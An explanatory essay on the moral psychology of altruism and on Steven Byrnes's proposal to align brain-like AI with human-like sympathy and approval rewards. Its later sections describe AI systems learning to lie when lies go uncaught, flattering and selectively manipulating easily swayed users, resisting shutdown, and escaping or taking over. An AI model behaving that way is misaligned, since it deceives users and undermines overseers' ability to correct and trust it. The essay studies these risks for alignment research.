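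According to the Canadian Book Review Annual's review of *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder holds that pleasure represents a change in how far our desires are satisfied. On this view, Ingrid feels pleasure at Paul's recovery because it satisfies a desire she already has, much as Butler thought. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found many of its bolder generalisations questionable and urged caution about theories built on a young science.

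Peter Carruthers thinks this order is backwards. In *Pleasure and Desire* (2025), he argues that pleasure is an ingredient of every desire, because wanting something means representing it as pleasant. When Ingrid imagines visiting Paul, her brain evaluates the visit and responds with some degree of pleasure, which becomes part of how she represents the visit. She then weighs the visit against her other options. Carruthers also thinks some pleasures are hard to explain by desire. For example, people enjoy finishing a tedious job, but they rarely want it to continue.

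In *Human Motives*, Carruthers (2023) says he believes that pleasure enters into almost every decision, but he argues that whether this leads to hedonism depends on what pleasure is. If pleasure were an intrinsically good property of experiences, hedonism would follow. But he thinks pleasure represents its object as good, roughly as sight represents a tomato as red. A cook who picks the red tomatoes wants ripe tomatoes, not an experience of redness. Likewise, Ingrid's pleasure at the thought of Paul's recovery makes the recovery seem good, and she pursues the recovery itself.

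Some philosophers dispute the comparison with sight. They think a pleasant experience works more like an instruction to get more of that experience, which would bring hedonism back. Carruthers's theory also has an awkward consequence. He thinks pleasure tracks adaptive value, meaning roughly what would help an animal survive and reproduce, and that it can do so accurately or inaccurately. If Ingrid is devoted to a dying friend who can do nothing more for her or her family, her desire to comfort him might count as a mistake, though it would still be altruistic and few people would call it an error.

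Schroeder and Carruthers would disagree about Ingrid if depression stopped her from feeling any pleasure but her reward system kept learning normally. Schroeder could say she still wants Paul to be well. Carruthers would have to say she has lost that desire, in his sense, though she might still intend to help.

Some evidence favours separating wanting from pleasure. May reports that Kent Berridge and colleagues manipulated the brains of rats and found that an animal's motivation to get something can be separated from its enjoyment of it. Schroeder used this work against Carolyn Morillo, who had defended hedonism by arguing that the brain's reward centre and pleasure centre are the same. Carruthers could reply that the rats may have kept an urge to act, which he thinks is part of emotion but distinct from pleasure.

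### Elaine and the electric shocks

Only experiments can show whether rewarded kindness is unselfish, since philosophers can show no more than that it might be. The social psychologist Daniel Batson has spent decades on the question. His empathy-altruism hypothesis, set out in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), is that feeling sympathy for someone in need makes people want to help for that person's own sake.

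In their best-known experiment, Batson and colleagues (1981) had 44 female students watch a young woman called Elaine on what they thought was live video. Elaine, who was an actor, appeared to receive electric shocks at random moments while doing a task. She seemed so distressed by the first shocks that an assistant asked whether the student would take her place.

The researchers varied two things. Some students had read a questionnaire suggesting that Elaine shared their values and interests, which was meant to increase their sympathy, while others read one suggesting that she was very different. Some students also knew that they could leave after watching two rounds if they didn't help. The rest would have to keep watching. The table gives the percentage who offered to take the shocks themselves:

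| | Elaine seems different | Elaine seems similar |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving is easy | 18% | 91% |
| Leaving is hard | 64% | 82% |

If people help only to end their own discomfort, they should help less when they can simply leave. The students who thought Elaine was different from them behaved this way, and only two (18%) volunteered when leaving was easy. Ten (91%) of those who thought she was similar volunteered even when leaving was easy. But each group had only 11 people.

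Sympathetic students may instead have helped Elaine because they expected the memory of her to bother them after they left the room. Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009) tested this by leading some people to expect that a memory technique would soon make them forget the person in need. People who felt little sympathy helped less when they expected to forget, but those who felt more sympathy helped about as much either way.

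A second possibility is that sympathetic people help because they want to look good. Archer, Gollwitzer and colleagues (1981) argued that helping depended on more than emotion and perspective-taking, and they were particularly interested in whether people felt evaluated. Fultz and colleagues (1986) then gave students a chance to spend time with a lonely woman when neither she nor the experimenter would know if they declined. Those who felt more sympathy still offered more time.

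People might also help for the joy of hearing that things have improved. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) describes three experiments that tested this. In one, some participants would hear how the woman was doing if they helped, while others wouldn't. In the other two, participants could choose whether to hear an update after learning how likely she was to have improved. None of the experiments supported the idea that sympathetic people help to get this joy.

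Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1997) proposed that empathy makes people see part of themselves in the other person, so helping that person is a way of helping themselves. May doubts that this makes helping egoistic. Nobody who volunteers to take Elaine's shocks believes that she is Elaine. Someone confused about which of them was suffering would presumably also be confused about whom to help.

Batson and Shaw (1991) concluded in *Evidence for Altruism* that the experiments challenge the assumption that all motivation is egoistic. Sober and Wilson were less convinced, and *Evolution, Altruism and “Internal Reward” Explanations* (Brunero, 2002) examines their complaint that psychologists can always invent another internal reward to explain an apparently altruistic act. Byrnes's theory seems to make this complaint impossible to answer, because under that theory every such act really does involve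 an internal reward.

However, Batson's experiments test what people are aiming at, not whether helping is rewarded. A student who wanted to feel better could leave, but leaving wouldn't satisfy one who wanted Elaine's suffering to stop, because the shocks would continue. The results favour the second motive, even if an inherited circuit made Elaine's suffering feel bad in the first place. They can't rule out every egoistic motive, but each experiment has made the remaining ones less plausible.

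### The easier way to feel better

Batson's sympathetic students stayed to help, but Sympathy Reward also gives people an incentive to avoid thinking about someone else's pain. Suppose Ingrid gets a reward of −0.5 each moment she thinks about Paul's pain, and she has come to expect this. If she switches to thinking about football, the reward rises to 0, so the prediction error is 0 − (−0.5), or +0.5. This positive error reinforces the switch, making her a little more likely to think about football the next time Paul comes to mind.

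She can get the same relief by deciding that he is exaggerating or that he brought it on himself. Lerner and Simmons (1966) found something like this when they had women watch another student apparently receive painful shocks. Those who expected her suffering to continue thought less of her than those who had been able to end it. People seem to devalue a victim most when they can't help, which makes sense if devaluing her is the only relief available. But Lerner explained it differently, arguing that people need to believe the world is just.

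Other work by Batson's group helps reconcile this with his earlier results. Shaw, Batson and Todd (1994) let students choose which version of a homeless man's appeal to hear. Students who knew that a demanding request for help would follow were less likely to choose the version designed to arouse sympathy. The women watching Elaine could not avoid sympathy in this way, because they had already seen her suffer by the time the assistant asked for help.

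Reward can teach people to look away from suffering without their aiming at comfort, just as it can strengthen a desire without being what the person desires. So looking away doesn't prove that people only ever wanted to feel better. If Ingrid explicitly considered ignoring Paul to have a pleasant evening, she would have to think of him suffering alone, and the plan would probably repel her, which is why the habit works best when she doesn't notice it.

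But people don't always look away. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes gives four reasons they keep paying attention: anxiety, love, a general drive to think about people, and the wish to seem compassionate. Some of these explanations are stronger than others.

Anxiety can keep a painful thought in mind, which would explain why a parent can't stop thinking about a sick child. But it wouldn't necessarily make the parent help, since worried people sometimes freeze or avoid the hospital. Love and the drive to think about people may be more important, though Byrnes hasn't yet explained how either works.

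People often feel better after helping than they did before they learned of the problem. If Sympathy Reward only relieved distress, helping would just return them to how they felt before, so Byrnes attributes the extra pleasure to Approval Reward, the part of his account he has worked out best. But some of it may also come from the friend's delight. A friend whose pain has just stopped is usually delighted, and in Byrnes's own circuit that delight is rewarding too.

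The wish for approval can also encourage people to look away. Byrnes discusses why people who get involved with a problem and don't completely solve it often get more blame than those who never went near it. He explains that we judge how caring people are by how they respond to suffering in front of them, so we learn nothing about those who were elsewhere. If so, Ingrid can protect her reputation by visiting Paul and being visibly upset, or by never finding out that he is ill. The wish for approval should therefore keep her attention on Paul mainly when other people know that she knows he is ill.

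Byrnes could strengthen his answer with his own account of desire. Once Ingrid wants Paul to be well, she wants to solve the problem of his illness, which requires thinking about it. She should therefore keep thinking about it when she can help, but much less when she can't. This would also explain why people who avoid a sick friend sometimes come back as soon as somebody gives them a job.

### Which kind of selfish?

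Ingrid's kindness depends on rewards in her own brain, and on Byrnes's account it would fade without them. If that made her kindness selfish, the word "selfish" would also apply to a man who dies saving a stranger, and it would no longer distinguish kind people from cold ones.

The egoist needs the stronger claim that Ingrid ultimately wants her own benefit. Sympathy Reward doesn't support this claim, because it teaches her to value Paul's well-being. But it does make her kindness less reliable than she may think, since the same reward can teach her to avoid thinking about Paul.

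Approval Reward gives the egoist a better case. When Ingrid hopes Paul will admire her chapter, she wants something for herself. Butler thought this was no more self-love than wanting a friend to be happy, since another person's esteem is also outside oneself. He was right that it isn't a desire for pleasure, but it isn't a desire for Paul's good either. If she sits with him in hospital partly because she wants to be the sort of friend people admire, her motives are mixed, and she may not know in what proportion.

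The self-regarding motive can still be good for Paul. Sympathy Reward responds to how he seems to feel, so it gives Ingrid some reason to make him feel better even against his wishes. Byrnes's examples include secretly putting antidepressants in unhappy people's drinks and the lobotomies doctors once performed. He thinks people usually reject such ideas because Approval Reward discourages them. Paul would be furious if he found out, and Ingrid cares what he thinks of her.

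## Would human-like social rewards make an AI care about people?

Byrnes uses the term "brain-like AGI" for an AI that would learn and plan by algorithms similar to those of the human brain. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that could learn almost any job a person can. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so claims about how it would behave are predictions from theory. Its programmers would have to write its reward function, the rule that determines its rewards.

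Humans are the best-known case of learners who sometimes come to care about strangers, so Byrnes uses human rewards as a starting point. He reasons that if people can do things that lead to a good future, a sufficiently human-like AI could too, and that if they can't, we are in trouble whatever the AI is like.

### Somebody has to write the reward function

A reward function only a few lines long can determine almost everything an AI ends up doing. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by practice. If it gets +1 for winning at Othello and −1 for losing, it becomes very good at Othello. If the signs are swapped, it becomes very good at losing, which takes completely different skills. Yet he thinks a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what to reward and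 the rest on how to maximize reward.

Rewards that sound sensible can encourage the wrong behavior. Suppose programmers punish an AI for lying. They can only punish the lies they notice, so they are really punishing it for getting caught. If each lie is worth 1 to the AI, the penalty for getting caught is 10, and the programmers catch one lie in five, the average result of lying is 1 − 2 = −1. If the AI gets so good at lying that they catch only one lie in a hundred, the average rises to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the AI does better by lying.

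Byrnes thinks human conscience partly escapes this problem because the brain's reward circuits respond to thoughts as well as to events. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he points out that a person's reward function has access to thoughts that friends can't see. If the thought of lying brought the AI a punishment of 2, the total would be −1.1 even if the programmers caught only one lie in a hundred. Almost all the reward functions in the research literature depend only on what the AI does and what happens next. Byrnes calls them "behaviorist".

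### Are language models different?

Developers train today's language models mostly to predict text that people wrote. They then adjust the models with reinforcement learning, often using people's ratings of answers or automatic checks of whether the answers are correct. Developers don't build in an innate circuit for sympathy or approval, but the models still often act as if they cared about approval. Byrnes attributes this to the models having learned to imitate people who do.

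In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that an AI can achieve impressive things in only two ways. It can imitate what a skilled person would do, in which case it will tend to pick up ordinary human decency too. Or it can search for whatever actions bring about an outcome it wants, in which case it will be ruthless unless someone prevents this. Byrnes thinks imitation alone can't produce artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people, so he expects developers to eventually rely on the second method, either in language models or in something new.

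A commenter replied that a model could start from imitation, go on to pursue outcomes, and keep its original human-like goals. A very good imitator of humans would also imitate their ability to invent things. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment about language models sealed in a box for thousands of years. To make progress like humanity's, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks this would gradually outweigh what they had learned from people.

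By late 2026, AI models had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so Byrnes's doubts about how far language models can go now look weaker. But we can't infer from these proofs whether a model would still behave well after much more training on outcomes.

Other critics doubt that anyone will sell ruthless AI, because businesses want products that are predictable and easy to direct. Byrnes replied that a dangerous AI could behave well until it no longer had to, and that researchers build some systems simply because they are impressive. Another reader objected to treating ruthlessness as the default, since humans are our only example of general intelligence and most are sociable. Byrnes answered that people who understood their victims perfectly well have practised slavery and torture, so it must be possible to understand others without caring about them. This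 is a good argument that an AI could be intelligent and cruel, but a weaker argument that it would be cruel by default.

### What sympathy alone would do

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers giving an AI Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward but no pleasure in an enemy's suffering, by fixing the friend/enemy parameter at a positive value. The AI could still stand up to a bully out of sympathy for the victims. But in the human circuit, people use their own feeling concepts to read other people's feelings, so an AI that never felt spite might be bad at recognising it. Byrnes suggests that it might need a little spite, perhaps only during training. A commenter suspects that friendliness and hostility develop together, and that systems would increasingly resist attempts to separate them as they became more capable.

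Sympathy Reward would make the AI want people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, even if they didn't agree to its methods. Byrnes imagines it strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips, or killing everyone and filling the universe with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. An AI with this one goal would also have reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it could produce no more pleasure once it was off.

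He hopes Approval Reward would counteract this, as he thinks it does in people, where it helps explain why most don't drug their unhappy friends. An AI that took pride in being honest and in respecting people's wishes would dislike the heroin plan even if it would work.

Simply rewarding an AI for satisfying people wouldn't make it care about them. If it wanted people to be pleased with its answers today, it would learn to be convincing. If it wanted them to be pleased in the long run, it might take control and change what pleases them.

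### Approval can also produce flattery

Suppose Ingrid asks an AI what it thinks of her latest chapter. If the AI learns from her approval, praising the chapter will get it more reward, and adding one small complaint will get it more still if she likes to think she can take criticism.

Language models already have this problem. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

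Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested eleven models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more. Training on such ratings would therefore reward the model for answers that make people less willing to repair their relationships.

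Some of this comes from the ratings themselves. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benade and Procaccia analysed mathematically how training on human preferences can increase flattery. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a second model to score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, then rewards the language model for high scores. If answers that agree with the user tend to score higher, training will make the model agree more.

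Flattery can also turn into manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

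A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay called RLHF basically "pure Approval Reward training". The comparison is useful, but it leaves out the part of Approval Reward that Byrnes cares about most. A thumbs-up depends on the answer somebody read, not on what the model was thinking, so it can't reward pride in an honest answer that nobody will check. The evidence on flattery is a serious warning about rewarding visible approval, but nobody has tested a reward that also responds to imagined approval.

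### Two routes to pride

Byrnes distinguishes two ways people come to be proud of a trait, and thinks one would be much more useful for AI than the other. His example is Bob, a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine, so he learns about it and imagines their approval. On the "desire-first" route, Bob simply loves wine. Hearing someone else talk about it excites him, and the excitement turns into admiration for that person. He then imagines how such people would see him, and feels proud.

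The person-first route gives programmers some control, because they can choose whose approval the AI wants. But if they choose Hugh, who values honesty, they still can't choose which of his preferences the AI will learn to satisfy. Suppose he approves of 100 answers that all seem honest, but only 80 of them are. Then the AI has got approval 100 times for seeming honest and only 80 times for being honest. Byrnes expects an AI trained this way to lie and cheat for status. Programmers might try to stop training while the AI was still getting approval honestly, but he doubts it would learn real honesty before it learned to look honest.

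He therefore prefers the desire-first route. The programmers would make the AI find confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful. The AI would then admire people who explain things clearly, and come to take pride in being clear and truthful itself. Any capable AI would want to avoid being confused, because that gets in the way of its plans, but pride might also make it want to avoid confusing people.

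Byrnes isn't sure how a private taste becomes pride. He used to think it happens because people assume others share their enthusiasms, as the boy with the video game seemed to. But a highly intelligent AI would soon correct a false assumption. He now suspects that thoughts about oneself and thoughts about other people interfere with each other in some way that doesn't depend on a mistake, and so would be more likely to last.

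Byrnes's case for the desire-first route relies heavily on his own experience. He thinks this route explains why he is so scrupulous about honesty and so eager to share what he has worked out, and he admits that he may like the idea partly because it is familiar. But plenty of people love solving puzzles and don't mind misleading others. To use this route, programmers would need to know why curiosity leads to honesty in only some people. Byrnes plans to look for answers in personality research.

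### What programmers would have to build

Byrnes lists three requirements. The AI needs concepts of human feelings that the reward function can identify, since reward code has the same symbol grounding problem as a hypothalamus. The AI also has to use those concepts when it notices people, and its thoughts about their feelings have to trigger reward.

Programmers could make the concepts findable by giving the AI feelings of its own and copying the human concept finder. Or they could let it watch many videos of people, then search its network for the concepts it had learned and label them. Byrnes leans towards the second option. He doubts that anyone could write the concepts in by hand, because a concept of sadness is useful mostly for its links to everything else the AI knows. All these methods would be easier with a detailed theory of human emotions, which nobody has.

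Getting the AI to notice people looks easier. Engineers can already build good detectors for faces and speech, and they could reward the AI slightly for paying attention to people.

An AI could get Sympathy Reward from videos, but not Approval Reward, because nobody in a video is reacting to the AI. For Approval Reward, it would need to talk to people who could be pleased or annoyed with it. Byrnes notes that programmers could choose whom the AI admired, which parents can't do with their teenagers.

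Researchers have tried simple social rewards before, in simulated worlds where several AI agents learn at once. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and colleagues penalised agents for having more than the others (guilt) or less (envy). If one agent has 10 apples and four others have 2 each, a guilt weight of 0.8 reduces the first agent's reward to 10 − 0.8 × 8 = 3.6, so it would do better if everyone had 5. Guilt helped agents share the work of cleaning a river, and envy helped them avoid overharvesting, because envious agents punished greedy ones. But the researchers could give each agent information about the others' rewards directly. A machine living among people would have to work out how they felt, which is the problem Byrnes's first ingredient has to solve.

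Another experiment gave language models something like the overlap between self and other that Millidge thinks produces empathy. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained models to process statements about themselves and statements about others more similarly inside their networks. They tested the models with a story about a burglar who asks which room holds the valuable object. After the training, the share of deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% in one model, and from 100% to 9.3% and 2.7% in two larger ones, with little effect on their other abilities.

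These effects are large, but the test is narrow. A model might tell the burglar the right room out of honesty, or because it has partly confused the burglar's search with its own. Byrnes's argument against empathy by default is another reason for caution. A capable AI has to distinguish what happens to it from what happens to others, so further training may undo the overlap wherever it leads to mistakes. Overlap is also not the same as concern. An AI that represented Ingrid's hunger much like its own need for electricity would understand her better, but it would still need a reason to feed her.

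### Who would count as a person?

An AI with social rewards could apply them to too few things or too many. It might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria. Or it might care so much about the welfare of teddy bears that it gave them resources people needed.

Human sympathy is unstable in the same way. Byrnes notes that someone who regards bees as little machines may start caring about them after reading an essay, or because their friends do. People also tend to stop seeing somebody as a person when sympathy would be painful. An AI could learn to do the same, and anyone relying on its sympathy could not easily notice.

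Programmers could tune the detectors to respond to humans but not animals. Byrnes leans towards this because he thinks the AI would treat animals well to the extent that people wanted it to. Readers who think most people treat farm animals badly will find this less reassuring than he does.

One commenter worried about an AI that cared about everyone, but much less about those who were distant or held different views. An AI built for national security might care less about foreigners, for example. Another commenter pointed out that people want approval only from those whose opinions matter to them. They don't care whether birds approve of their lunch, and a powerful AI might care as little about our opinions. *Morality as Cooperation Part III* raises the danger that AIs will cooperate mainly with each other and come to see humans as irrelevant or as a threat. Detectors for human faces wouldn't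 prevent this by themselves, since people can recognise an outsider's face and still not care what the outsider thinks.

### Would good conduct survive extreme power?

Some critics think human morality depends on people having roughly equal power. We evolved among others who could punish or abandon us, and most of us still live among such people. An AI that nobody could punish might still want admiration but no longer show restraint.

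Byrnes went back and forth on this question for a long time and sets out both sides as a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist first points out that when Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. An AI far cleverer than everyone around it might find the idea of getting caught absurd, and then nothing would stop it from being dishonest. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it and then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more.

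The optimist replies that people also try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character, and they don't try to brainwash the cartoon character into liking them. Byrnes also noticed that he worries about being caught in a lie even by people who wouldn't mind, but annoying people by disagreeing with them hardly bothers him if he is confident that he is right. He concludes that he mainly fears failing to be the honest person he believes he is.

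However, people can replace an imagined audience. One reader of Byrnes's 2025 essay described replacing the imagined person whose approval they sought with a fictional character they had chosen. The reader then began to feel proud of selfish acts, and the deaths of loved ones had little emotional effect. This is one person's account of an unusual experiment, but an AI that could edit its own code might find the swap much easier.

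History offers only weak evidence. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about thirty years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee never had absolute power, and even dictators depend on guards and generals who might turn on them. According to *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few*, it is unclear whether an adult with unlimited power would settle into anything reasonable. Byrnes concludes that virtue can survive extreme inequality only if the motives are set up correctly, which is one reason he favours the desire-first route.

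### Could sympathy win in the end?

Byrnes's pessimist also fears that an AI with both sympathy and pride would slowly find a way around its pride. Suppose sympathy makes it want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, while pride makes it want to follow their norms. It could shift those norms a little each year, without ever breaking one, until people approved of living on heroin drips.

The optimist answers that an intelligent AI would notice what it was doing and disapprove. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, but a single powerful AI could look ahead. Its pride could also depend on its whole life, including where it was leading people.

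The optimist adds that very weak sympathy would have no effect and very strong sympathy would outweigh everything else, so some strength in between should be right. But that strength may stop being safe as the AI becomes more capable. Suppose a plan to drug everyone would add 10 units of pleasure, and the AI's reluctance to override people's wishes subtracts 3. If sympathy has a weight of 0.1, the total is 1 − 3 = −2, so the AI rejects the plan. If it later becomes able to add 1,000 units, the total is 100 − 3 = 97, so it accepts the plan. The same weight would remain safe only if the AI's reluctance grew along with its abilities, or if some of its principles didn't trade off against pleasure at all. Tests on a weaker AI might not reveal the problem.

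### Should the AI's reactions keep learning?

Byrnes uses "visceral reactions" to mean the learned responses that make a thought seem good or bad to the AI. Programmers could train these reactions by labelling examples, such as honest and dishonest reports, and would then have to decide whether to stop training them.

If the programmers keep training the AI's reactions, it will eventually meet situations where the labels are wrong. For example, it might invent a technology that nobody understands and describe it misleadingly, and people might label the description honest. The AI would then learn that misleading people like this is good. If the programmers stop training the reactions, they will slowly go out of date as the AI's other ideas change. An AI that learned to care about people before anyone could copy a mind into a computer might not know what to feel about the copies.

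The dilemma also applies more broadly, to an AI's values. If programmers lock in the belief that torture is wrong, they also prevent moral progress and make the AI brittle when its understanding of the world changes, but if they lock in nothing, they can't predict what it will want.

Byrnes found both choices so unattractive that he kept rejecting every plan because of one or the other. He now thinks the AI should mostly keep learning, since people do, and that it could use foresight to protect the values it cares about. But continued learning also gives a persuasive AI more chances to influence the people who supply the labels. The AI would have to take enough pride in honesty to protect the training that maintains that pride.

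### An AI that argues back

Byrnes's tentative choice is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", an AI that wants to work out what is true and tell people, even if they don't like it. He would give it read-only access to books and websites and have it discuss its ideas with people. If Ingrid's chapter had a mistake, this AI would tell her, and keep telling her even if she changed the subject.

He prefers this to a merely helpful assistant because most people don't think it's kind or helpful to keep pressing a disagreement, so an AI that modelled itself on the ordinary idea of helpfulness would learn to let mistakes go. He also prefers it to an AI that acts on its own judgement, because people have a chance to refuse an adviser's mistaken advice.

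In making this choice, he assumes an emergency in which someone has already built a powerful, ruthless brain-like AI, other groups will build their own within a year or two, and efforts to stop them have failed. The AI's main job would be to work out how to protect the world from the next one. People who expect slower progress or more effective regulation have less reason to accept his ranking of the options.

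Even if his assumptions hold, he expects the plan to fail, and he favors it only because the other plans seem worse. The AI might be wrong, as honest and disagreeable people often are, or it might be right but nobody might believe it. It might escape and take over if it cared too much about the future, and it would give poor advice if it cared too little. He thinks some people strike the right balance, so an AI might too.

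But people may be poor evidence that an AI could be both highly capable and reliably guided by approval. A comment under *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a companion essay by Byrnes, suggests that people who act only as others would approve may be less capable as a result.

One commenter on Byrnes's notes proposed avoiding the problem by making AIs averse to risk, an idea developed by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Such an AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world, whatever its other values were. Byrnes replied with an example in which an AI can rebel with a 50% chance of success, give pleasing but useless advice for a certain $500, or give honest advice. If people reject the honest advice, a rival AI destroys everyone and the first AI gets nothing. A strong preference for the certain $500 would discourage rebellion, but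 it would also encourage flattery. Giving honest advice would also be worse for the AI than rebelling unless people accepted the advice more than half the time.

The commenter answered that people could let a trusted AI carry out its plans, so it wouldn't have to persuade them. Byrnes thought this would give up the control that made the payments matter, because an AI free to act in the world could take what it wanted without much risk.
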